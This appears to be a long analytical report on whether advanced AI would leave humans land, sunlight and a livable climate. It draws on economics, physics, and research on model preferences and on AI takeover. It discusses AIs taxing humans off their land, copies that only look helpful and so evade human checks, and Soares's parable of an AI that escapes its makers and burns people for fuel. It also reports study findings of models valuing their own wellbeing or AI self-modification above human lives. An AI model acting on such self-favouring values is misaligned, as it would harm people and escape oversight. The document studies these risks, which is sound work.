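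Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing their people. Such states can buy the loyalty of important groups, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, goes further, claiming that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. The comparison therefore supports the fear that people would lose influence more strongly than the fear that they would lose their livelihood. However, a state run by AI would not need people to staff its ministries and army, as even generous oil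 states have.

For this reason, public payments might not solve the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could eat and pay rent. But they would depend on the government far more than it depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the weakness moves from the economy to the state. *Position* recommends passing the taxes early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens.

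*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, offers a more hopeful reply. A-corps might come to control a large part of the economy, but humans could still elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments could redistribute the wealth, especially to people who lost their jobs. This is possible, and humans hold all the votes today. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they worry that voting would come to decide very little as politicians turned to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

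### Taxes that human owners cannot pay

If AIs had votes, or enough influence over those who did, they could take land from humans through a tax alone, without breaking any property law. A government might, for example, tax every hectare at 80% of what its most profitable use would earn after other costs. The hectare in the example could earn $5,000 a year under solar panels, so its owner would owe $4,000. A machine running a solar farm there would keep $1,000, but a human growing wheat would have only $300 to put toward the tax and would soon have to sell.

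The tax rate would be the same for everyone, and economists have long liked such taxes because they don't discourage anyone from using land well. The government could make the tax harmless to humans by returning enough of the money to them. But if it paid every resident the same amount, and AIs outnumbered humans a thousand to one, humans together would receive about a thousandth of the money. AIs that can copy themselves could also add voters much faster than humans can by raising children.

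One objection is that a tax which ruins unproductive owners could one day ruin the AIs that voted for it, much as Assadi argues about outright theft. This objection has some force, but less than it has against theft, because governments often change tax rates without frightening every investor, and AIs could write in exemptions for themselves. Another objection is that majorities often leave small groups in peace. Other Americans could easily tax the Amish off their farms but don't. However, they would gain very little by doing so, and the Amish grow crops that other people buy. In a machine economy, AIs might gain more by taxing humans off their land, and humans might produce nothing that AIs would buy.

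Humans would be much better placed if they refused to give AIs the vote and put limits on land taxes into their constitutions beforehand. Critch and Tsimerman's story shows why they might not do this, since the AIs that gain political rights in the story are popular and govern well for years. AIs without a vote could still lobby, advise ministers and pay for campaigns, as companies do now.

### A model in which human numbers fall to zero

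In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test this idea with a mathematical model of two populations. The model leaves out land and prices, but it shows how competition among AIs could gradually make them less helpful, even if none of them plans to harm anyone.

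The AIs belong to lineages, which are families of copies that share the same program and equipment. In each cycle of training and use, a copy either serves humans or works only for its own lineage. Serving humans uses a fraction *c* of the resources the copy could have used to make more copies. Each cycle, there is a probability *p* that a failure strikes the whole lineage and its copies need repair. Humans try to repair the copies that served them, so serving humans acts as insurance, and the lineages that do the right amount of it grow fastest in the long run.

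If humans always recognise the helpful copies and reward them only with repairs, the share of copies that serve humans settles at

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*h*

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number, and at one if it gives more than one. Here *h* is the lineage's ability to repair itself, divided by the humans' ability to repair it. If failures strike in 2% of cycles and service takes 10% of a copy's resources, a lineage that cannot repair itself has 20% of its copies serve humans. If it can repair itself a tenth as well as humans can, the share falls to about 10%. At about a fifth, it reaches zero.

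Lo and Zhao then assume that copies that serve humans speed up human population growth, that selfish copies slow it, and that both effects strengthen as the ratio of AIs to people rises. If a helpful copy does twice as much good as a selfish one does harm, and these effects can grow without limit, humans need at least a third of the copies to serve them, so a share of 10% is far too low.

In this version of the model, the human population can fall to zero only if the helpful share is below what humans need and the AIs can outgrow humans without human help. The share can drop that low because AIs get better at repairing themselves, because they become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly, or because people stop checking which AIs deserve help. Checking takes effort, and if everyone enjoys the benefits equally, people who leave it to others do better. When the humans' capacity for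 repair depends on their own numbers, a decline in those numbers leads to further decline. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated runs that had the same starting point but different random failures.

Humans are safer if AIs cannot repair themselves at all. If the human population shrank, people could repair fewer AIs, so the AI population would also shrink and do less harm to humans. Under the model's assumptions, this prevents the human population from falling to zero.

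Human control helps only within limits. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans punish selfish copies by restricting how much they can multiply, but misjudge a tenth of all copies. A cut of less than about 12% is too weak to make serving humans worthwhile, while one of more than about 56% favours copies that merely look helpful, because honest copies are mistakenly punished too often. Once humans lose control over which AIs multiply, helpfulness dies out if it no longer gives AIs an advantage.

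The model somewhat supports the worry about gradual displacement, because it shows that AIs' dependence on humans protects humans only while it lasts. It cannot show that AIs would harm humans, because Lo and Zhao assume that selfish copies do. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Change could also be very slow. In some of their simulations, a typical AI population took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to settle near its final mix.

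### People without land or capital

Even if property stayed secure and humans kept control of government, people who lived on wages would be exposed. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect income to move from workers to the owners of computers, robots and AI. Wealth can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs, while each person has only one brain to work with. They report Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything.

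Most of the gains from the machines would therefore go to owners who are a small part of humanity. Whole countries could be in the same position as a worker without savings. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to AIs that own themselves. They favour giving everyone a share of capital, or a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxes on capital. These proposals assume that AI does what humans want and that governments are still willing to tax it for everyone's benefit.

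Many people also use land without formal title. In much of rural Africa, families hold fields by custom, and a chief or a community decides who may farm where. *The Dispossessed* (2026), a study of large land deals in Africa, casts doubt on some economists' expectation that such people will gain secure titles as land becomes scarce and valuable. It links the deals to dispossession and weaker customary authority, and finds that news coverage of property rights, corruption and farming rose near the sites of completed deals, compared with what would have been expected without them. If machines began to bid for such land, the payment might go to whoever could produce a title, and the families who farmed it might have to leave with nothing.

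## What it would cost machines to leave humans a territory

Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI could spare humans for about a billionth of its resources. Yet the solar company in the previous section would give up $5,000 a year on every hectare it left to a wheat farmer. Both estimates can be right, because sharing the Earth would mean giving up a great deal while machines had only the Earth, but very little once they had spread across the Solar System.

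The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited. They use standard physical data, such as the sizes and masses of the planets.

### Keeping the Earth lit

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled a distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². A planet of radius *R* blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², so the planet's share of the light is

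π*R*²/(4π*d*²) = *R*²/(4*d*²)

Yudkowsky's figures of 6.4 million metres for the Earth's radius and 150 billion metres for its distance from the Sun mean that the Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, the fraction behind his comparison with Arnault. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a paper on how much of the universe a civilisation could ever reach, gives that output as about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so the Earth's share is about 180 million gigawatts.

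To keep the Earth lit, the machines could leave a ring open all the way round the Dyson swarm. A fixed hole would not be enough, because the Earth moves its own width along its orbit about every seven minutes. If the collectors were almost as far out as the Earth, the ring would be 2*R* wide and 2π*d* long, where *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun. The ring would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000, which is roughly 94,000 times as much as a hole the width of the Earth.

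A swarm closer to the Sun would have to leave a much wider ring open. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, so its light reaches the Earth from a broad disc. People would see only a thin strip of that disc through a narrow slit near the Sun. To keep the whole disc visible, a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to leave open a ring covering about 0.7% of the sphere.

| Kind of gap | Collectors almost as far out as the Earth | Collectors at Mercury's distance |
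|---|---|---|
| A hole that follows the Earth | 4.5 parts in ten billion | About 1 part in 70,000 |
| A ring left open all year | About 4 parts in 100,000 | About 0.7% |

A hole could follow the Earth if the collectors had engines and moved aside as the Earth passed. The machines could also leave the ring open and put more collectors farther out to catch most of the light that missed the Earth. Or they could close the swarm completely and shine lamps on the Earth. If a tenth of the energy survived the conversion to electricity and back to light, the lamps would use about 5 parts in a billion of the Sun's output. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a question posted on LessWrong, notes that an AI nice enough to leave the Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources.

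The Earth would also need protection from the swarm's heat. Nearly all the energy the machines used would end up as heat, and a swarm inside the Earth's orbit would radiate it in every direction. If the swarm caught almost all the Sun's light and used the energy there, its heat would bring the Earth about as much energy as the Sun does now. That heat and the sunlight coming through the gap would together be lethal. The machines would have to point their radiators away from the plane of the Earth's orbit, or screen the Earth from the heat.

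Putting the collectors farther out would not remove this problem. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concludes that life on Earth could persist only if the sphere lay beyond the Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would warm. His example is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. The solar trade publication pv magazine reports that it would cover 22% of a full sphere at that distance. Machines that stopped there only to protect the climate would give up the other 78%, so they would have a strong reason to find a way to cool the Earth instead, an option Peters also suggests.

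To spare the Earth's sunlight, machines could have to give up anywhere from less than a billionth of the Sun's output to most of it. The loss would be near the low end only if they planned for the Earth from the start and then maintained the gap in their collectors that lets the sunlight through. Collectors drift and break down, so an unmaintained gap would gradually fill up.

### Feeding people on less land

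Farming now takes up about 4.8 billion hectares, according to the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about a third of all land, and a little under half of the land that is neither barren nor under ice. Two-thirds of this farmland is pasture.

People could live on much less land. Using combined data from about 38,700 farms, Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek calculated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need 3.1 billion hectares less farmland, a cut of 76%. That would leave about one billion hectares of farmland, or 7% of all land. At the 500 megawatt-hours per hectare assumed in the previous section, solar panels on the freed land would produce almost nine times as much energy as the world uses today.

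The remaining billion hectares would have to be decent cropland, because much of today's pasture is too dry, steep or cold for crops. Humans who depended on ordinary farming could not all survive on the worst land.

Food factories could change this. Some bacteria can live on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water, and a Finnish company already makes an edible protein powder from them. If factories turned a fifth of their electricity into food and nobody wasted any of the food, they would need 4,000 gigawatts to provide the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use. Solar panels could supply that from about 70 million hectares, which is a little less than the area of Turkey and about 0.5% of the world's land. Homes, roads and workplaces would need perhaps another 100 million hectares.

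The panels and factories could stand in a desert, so this technology might let humans live well on marginal land. But they would depend on it completely, and would starve if the factories stopped and they could not repair them. Farmers can save seed and start again after a bad year.

If machines were confined to the Earth, even the smallest of these areas, a billion hectares, would be a large share of their resources. It is 7% of the land, a fraction about 150 million times as large as the 4.5 parts in ten billion that machines with a Dyson swarm would give up. Machines could also put panels on the sea, but a billion hectares would still be 2% of the Earth's whole surface.

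### The heat of industry

Machines could make up for a shortage of sunny land by building nuclear power plants, but waste heat would then limit how much energy they could use. Almost all the energy that a factory or computer uses ends up as heat, however clean its source. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) examines what happens to a planet when this heat keeps growing.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre. The planet reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the rest, roughly 120 million gigawatts. Balbi and Lingam put human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20,500 gigawatts. One percent of the absorbed sunlight, 1.2 million gigawatts, is roughly 60 times that average.

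Six doublings would multiply energy use by 64, slightly more than is needed to reach the 1% level. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how quickly AI could expand physical industry, argues that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast episode about the economy after AI can do all human work, also reports an estimate of roughly one doubling a year, even under conservative assumptions. At that rate, industry would pass the 1% level in about six years if it began with all of today's energy use, or in 12 to 13 years if it began with a hundredth of it.

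Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple formula. If *T* is the average temperature measured from absolute zero, *A* the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, *S* the strength of the sunlight and *Q* the heat from industry per square metre of the Earth's surface, then

Δ*T*/*T* = (1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1

The fraction inside the brackets is the industrial heat divided by the absorbed sunlight. If it is 0.01 and *T* is 288 K, the warming is about 0.7°C.

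This estimate is probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and the extra water vapour that warm air holds. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations for the United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36°C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

A fuller estimate can use research on carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Doubling it traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. Heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, so if the climate responded to this heat as it does to carbon dioxide, the Earth would warm by about 1.8°C, with a range of about 1.5 to 2.4°C. This would add to the warming that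 people have already caused.

People could survive that, but the next doublings would be much worse. One more would bring the total to about 3.6°C, and another to about 7°C. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about 6°C could collapse the world's biodiversity, and research suggesting that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. The oceans also warm slowly, so most of the warming from one year's industry would arrive after several further doublings, and machines that waited for clear signs of harm would already have built far too much.

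The machines could raise the limit by removing greenhouse gases from the air. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that the gases people have added now trap 2.7 watts per square metre, so removing them all would offset slightly more than the 2.4 watts from industry. At one doubling a year, however, that would allow only about another year of growth. The machines could also shade the Earth, but crops need light, and a large shade would itself require industry in space.

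Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, since most of the light would have warmed the ground anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, panels that absorb all the light add 30% as much heat as a nuclear or fossil source of the same energy. Real panels add more heat for the same electricity, because they convert only about a fifth of the light. Dark panels also add more heat on pale desert sand than on grass, so filling the deserts first would spare farms but might not limit warming.

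Machines without humans to protect could let the planet get much hotter. Balbi and Lingam take a warming of 42°C as the point at which the Earth might begin to lose its water. By their formula, machines that accepted that much warming could release about 70 times as much industrial heat as under the 1% limit. Feedbacks would reduce that ratio, but the machines would still give up well over nine-tenths of their possible industry by keeping the Earth cool enough for people. Preserving the climate would therefore be a much larger sacrifice than leaving people the farmland. Moving people to poor land would not avoid this sacrifice, since heat from factories in one country would warm the deserts of another.

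### What a delay would cost

Machines could get around the heat limit by building in space, where they can keep adding radiators. Protecting the Earth's climate in the meantime would delay their expansion by about a month to three years, if Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses are right.

Whether that is a lot depends on what the AI wants. Suppose it wants to reach as many galaxies as possible. Because the universe is expanding, even a spacecraft that left today at the speed of light could reach only about 20 billion of them. Ord calculates that three more galaxies become unreachable each year, and that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of that volume, and even a million years' delay would lose only 0.02%.

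These shares hardly change for spacecraft speeds from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. They assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which most cosmologists expect but which is not settled. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. A star like the Sun uses roughly a ten-billionth of its fuel each year, and counting this would raise the loss from a year's delay by about half.

Soares's point that a head start has value still holds under this calculation, because a month's delay would lose about a quarter of a galaxy. But a patient AI would accept the delay in exchange for almost any improvement in its plans. Ord notes that a civilisation should be willing to wait a year if doing so raised its chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

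An AI might instead discount the future, valuing a result less the longer it has to wait for it. If its discount rate is *δ* a year, postponing everything by *t* years loses the fraction 1 − (1 − *δ*)^*t* of the value.

| What the AI cares about | Loss from a month's delay | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching galaxies, without discounting | About 1 part in 60 billion | About 1 part in 5 billion |
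| Results discounted by 1% a year | About 0.08% | 1% |
| Results discounted by 50% a year | About 6% | 50% |

For an AI with a discount rate of only 1% a year, a year's delay is about 50 million times as bad as it is for the patient AI. The discounting AI would also have little interest in galaxies, because Ord calculates that reaching half of them would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light, and at 1% a year a result 1,000 years away is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of the same result today. It would care mostly about what it could get from the Earth and its surroundings in the next few centuries. At a rate of 50%, it would care mostly about the next few years and might never see space as a substitute for the Earth's land.

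A patient AI would therefore lose much less by sparing humans. But in the kind of race Greenblatt worries about, even a patient AI could not ignore a month's delay. If two rivals both doubled their industry every year, the one that paused for a month would afterwards be about 6% smaller than the other.

### If the machines wanted the Earth or the Sun itself

Machines might use the Earth's rock as well as its surface or sunlight. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, the physicist Freeman Dyson's original proposal uses matter from Jupiter, which would require about 800 years of the Sun's total output to take apart and rearrange. The Earth would require only about a week's output, making it a more attractive source of material for an AI that already had a Dyson swarm.

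The Earth contains about half the matter in the four rocky inner planets, so machines that needed rock and metal would give up a lot by leaving it whole. But they would have little reason to start there, because lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes seven times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury, and 22 times as much as lifting it off the Moon. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how machines might take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn about half of it into mirrors. If thin mirrors like these were enough, the machines could build a complete swarm of them around the Sun without touching the Earth.

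Some people expect a superintelligence to dismantle the Sun, which holds more than 99% of the Solar System's matter. Most of the Sun's light now escapes into empty space. Machines could instead store its hydrogen to burn when they needed energy, and build things out of the remaining matter.

Pulling the whole Sun apart would take very roughly 20 million years' worth of its present energy output. The machines would need about 2,000 times the Sun's power output to do it in 10,000 years. The Sun has enough fuel for this, because fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,300 kilograms off its surface. Nobody knows whether machines could build reactors on that scale or get rid of their heat, so the 10,000 years is only a guess.

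Without the Sun, the Earth would freeze unless the machines lit it themselves. Powering lamps that replaced all its sunlight and wasted nine-tenths of their energy would require fusing about 2.8 tonnes of hydrogen a second. Over a billion years, that would use about 4 parts in 100 billion of the Sun's mass. The Earth could stay in its orbit if the machines kept the Sun's matter spread evenly inside that orbit. So an AI that cared slightly about humans could dismantle the Sun and still keep them alive, although they would depend on lamps that somebody else could switch off.

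Machines could also take part of the Sun and leave the rest burning. A thousandth of the Sun has about the mass of Jupiter. The Sun's elements heavier than helium, which machines would mostly build with, have more than 4,000 times the mass of the Earth. For machines that could mine the Sun, the Earth's matter would add very little to their supply.

### The years before machines leave the Earth

Humans are most expensive to spare while the machines are confined to the Earth.

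| How far the machines have expanded | What they leave to humans | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | Cropland for a plant-based diet | 7% of the land |
| The Earth | A climate that people can survive | Probably over 90% of the industry the planet could hold |
| The Solar System | The Earth's sunlight | Under a billionth of the Sun's light with a well-planned swarm, and 0.7% or more with a crude one |
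| The Solar System | The Earth's matter | About half of the rock in the inner planets |
| Many galaxies | Time, by expanding a year later | About one part in 5 billion |
| Many galaxies | The whole Solar System | One star out of at least 10²¹, by Ord's count |

Once industry had moved into space, the Earth might become marginal land itself. Night, clouds and slanting light reduce the average sunlight on the ground to under 200 watts per square metre, while a collector at Mercury's distance could get about 9,100 watts around the clock. Machines on Earth would also face rain, rust and strong gravity, and their heat would escape only through the atmosphere. Like the poorer of Ricardo's two fields, the planet might yield barely enough to justify the work of using it. Humans could then keep the fertile valleys as well as the deserts, because the machines would have better sites than either.

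That would not help humans if they died before it happened. With annual doubling, the machines could reach the heat limit within about 13 years, and they might not have moved most of their industry into space by then. They would have to limit their growth on Earth during the years when they would give up the most by doing so. An AI that foresaw that the restriction was temporary might accept it. It might also build only enough on Earth to launch the first factories to the Moon or Mercury, and continue growing from there.

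Humans would benefit more from machines expanding into space early than from the machine economy eventually growing large. If rockets were slow to develop, or if AIs valued quick results, the machines might use up the Earth before expanding. Even if they expanded early, an AI that cared nothing for humans could still come back for the Earth's sunlight and metal, even if they would add little to what it already had.

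## Whether AI systems would care enough about humans to pay that cost

If a patient AI bound for distant galaxies waited a year, it would lose only about one part in 5 billion of what it could achieve, so it would wait if it valued sparing humans at even a billionth of everything else it could achieve. That much concern for humans would be far too little for an AI that wanted only what it could build on Earth, because leaving people enough cropland would take up about 7% of the land.

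An AI that strongly valued something about humans might still be able to have it without leaving any of them free, or even alive.

### Caring about humans or about something like them

| What the AI values | How it could satisfy this with few resources | Would people keep land? |
|---|---|---|
| The survival of the human species | Keep a few thousand people | Very little |
| The survival of everyone now alive | House them all in shelters | Only the ground under the shelters |
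| Human happiness | Alter people so that anything makes them happy | Only if the altered people needed it |
| People's freedom to run their own lives | Give them a territory and stay out of it | Yes, though perhaps poor land |
| People's rights to what they already own | Leave them where they are | Yes, including good land |
| Human-looking behaviour, such as smiles or thanks | Run software that produces it | No |

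When Christiano argued with Soares about this, he defined kindness roughly as the amount of its resources an agent would use to help existing, weaker agents get what they want. An AI could not satisfy this preference by creating new people who were easier to please. Most people want to stay alive and live where they choose, so a kind AI would have some reason to leave them a territory. If it was only slightly kind, it might still offer them worse land than they had asked for.

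### Where slight care might come from

Christiano reasons from humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. Evolution was not directed at making people kind to weaker species, yet he thinks people would collectively use well over a millionth of their resources to protect what weak creatures want. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less kindness than that. He accepts that differences between evolution and AI training might lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but he considers a chance near zero absurd.

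AI developers also do some things that evolution did not. They first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, which teaches it to imitate people, including kind ones. Then they reward it for helpful and harmless answers. This training might give an AI some real regard for people, since it was rewarded throughout for treating them kindly. Christiano grants that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

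An AI with many jumbled goals is more likely to have at least one that involves some care for existing people. If it had 1,000 separate goals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of involving such care, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. This calculation assumes the goals are independent and stay fixed, but they might change one another.

Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness depended on a series of accidents. For instance, human ancestors traded favours and used empathy to predict what others would do. Christiano replied that if so many separate things made humans kinder, other minds probably have their own sources of kindness. This is a good argument against putting the chance of a kind AI near zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 5% and 50%. Human writing is also mixed evidence, because people who would pay a little to protect animals pay much more to eat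 them.

### Why slight care might not help people

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. They argue that an AI with all human values at a low weight would give humanity a small but good future once it had satisfied its other wants. But an AI with only some human-like drives might have something like curiosity and a love of conservation, neither of which would require free people to exist.

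They illustrate how much one missing value could matter by imagining an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. Such an AI would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this outcome, because engineers skilled enough to instill all the other values could probably instill that one too.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that an AI has a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish that this share allowed, in which case humanity would die as soon as one person wished for it. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of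 the many ways an AI could care a little, not as predictions. They guess instead that an AI would not pick up preferences just because its training text mentions them, and that any preference it did pick up would probably not survive once the AI began to examine and modify itself.

Soares told Christiano that he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, which he would value more. An AI could likewise pass over existing people because it could have people it liked better for the same resources.

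Christiano thinks this misdescribes ordinary kindness. When people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they usually try something else. An AI could notice that humans object to dying without having a complete theory of what is good for them. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them.

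Christiano has the stronger argument about bare survival, since wanting to live is one of the easiest human preferences to recognise. The arguments about human territory are more evenly matched. Most of the bad outcomes on Yudkowsky and Soares's list come from an AI that does things for people, and an AI that was unsure how to help could avoid those outcomes by setting aside some land and staying away from it. But developers mostly reward models for doing things for people and rarely for leaving them alone.

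### An AI that likes human approval

*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement, includes a parable by Soares about where such drives could lead. An AI escapes its makers, burns every human for fuel, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody watches. The puppets are vaguely human in shape, and their dances satisfy abstract drives that the AI learned in training.

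An example with made-up numbers shows how an AI could get from a harmless-looking drive to something like this. Suppose an AI comes out of training with a liking for human approval. It sets aside 4,000 gigawatts for this, the amount of electricity that would feed eight billion people from food factories. It could use the power in several ways:

- It could feed the eight billion and leave them free. Each person praises it five times a day and complains twice, so it gets a net 3 approvals from each.
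- It could feed the same people but alter their brains so that they approve of it once every waking minute, or 960 times a day.
- It could run simulated people on 20 watts each, roughly the power a human brain uses, and have each of them approve once a second.

| | Approvers | Net approvals each per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free people | 8 billion | 3 | 24 billion |
| Altered people | 8 billion | 960 | 7.7 trillion |
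| Simulated people | 200 billion | 86,400 | 17,000 trillion |

The simulated people produce 720,000 times as much approval as the free ones. The AI could easily supply the free people's electricity, but it would get more approval by using that electricity for simulations, and this would still be true if it had a thousand times the resources. Needing little electricity would therefore not protect the free people.

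A stricter preference would help somewhat. If the AI counted only approval from living bodies, it would choose the altered people. If it counted only approval from people whose brains nobody had altered, it might raise children to know nothing except reasons to praise it. It would choose free people only if it cared whether their lives were actually going well by their own standards. In that case it would care about the people themselves and treat their approval as a sign of how they were doing.

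Some evidence suggests that training gives models a preference for approval. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models pairs of questions and made each model answer the one it chose. The models strongly avoided questions where the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer. The effect was 310 points on the Elo rating scale, which means that a model would pick such a question about 14% of the time when it was paired with an otherwise similar one.

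The same models favoured questions where a good answer could greatly help the asker, and askers who sounded distressed. These choices look more like care, but a model that wanted to be thanked would often choose the same question as one that wanted to comfort an unhappy person, so the choices cannot show which motive a model has. The question labels also came from the models, which agreed only moderately on them.

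Wang and colleagues found other preferences that no developer had obviously trained for. Nearly every model preferred questions whose ideal answers resembled what it wrote when told to write anything it liked, and the models disliked real estate tasks. These findings equally support Christiano's picture of minds with many stray preferences and Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that nobody can predict what those preferences will be.

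### What models choose when lives are at stake

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known study of how models value human lives. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for wavering. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

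*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*))/√(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a gap into a probability. If the gap equals the combined spread, given by the square root, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. The scores fitted larger models' choices better. The largest models' preferences were circular in under 1% of cases, meaning that they preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

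To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers and fitted a curve for each group of people:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

*N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* differ between groups. Setting two groups' curves equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny favouring any country's people.

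The shape of the curve may matter more for human survival than the exchange rates do. On a logarithmic curve, going from one person to ten adds as much value as going from 800 million to eight billion. For an AI that really valued lives this way, going from one person to 8,000 would add about two-fifths as much value as going from one to eight billion. No one has shown that the curve holds at such numbers. If it did, the AI might want to keep a small reserve for humans but see little added value in leaving them a whole country.

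Some of the findings were more comforting. Larger models mostly disliked outcomes that would give them power through physical force.

Later studies cast doubt on whether these scores describe anything fixed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked the same questions with no setting and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

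The overall ranking barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. If an AI cares only slightly about humans, that stability matters more than the shifting rates. Sparing humans might take anything from a billionth to a large share of the AI's resources, so a twofold or threefold error in how much it values a life would rarely change whether it spared them. The self-modification result is more worrying because the ranking reversed in a choice between a human life and something an AI might want for itself.

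Anthropic has found similar shifts. Trhlik and colleagues say the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on its tests of the model, describes preferences that changed substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. Wang and colleagues note that the system cards for this model and two earlier Claude releases measure preferences between tasks on just five features, including how difficult, urgent or harmful a task is. Such measurements reveal little about what a model would give up for people who were in its way.

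A model can also rank outcomes without doing anything to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured which outcomes seven models preferred, mostly saving different numbers of people of various religions or countries, or animals of various species. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, accident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges compared the entries without seeing which outcome each would fund. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high beat entries for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

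Urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, beating entries with no prize attached only 40.5% of the time. So consequences did affect their work when the prize would fund a cause that developers had probably trained them to avoid. The models might not have believed that an imaginary sponsor was real, which weakens the main result a little. Still, the result fits Greenblatt's worry that an AI could sincerely prefer human survival and never act on it.

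*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. Studies of models' behavior should therefore count for more than studies of their stated preferences.

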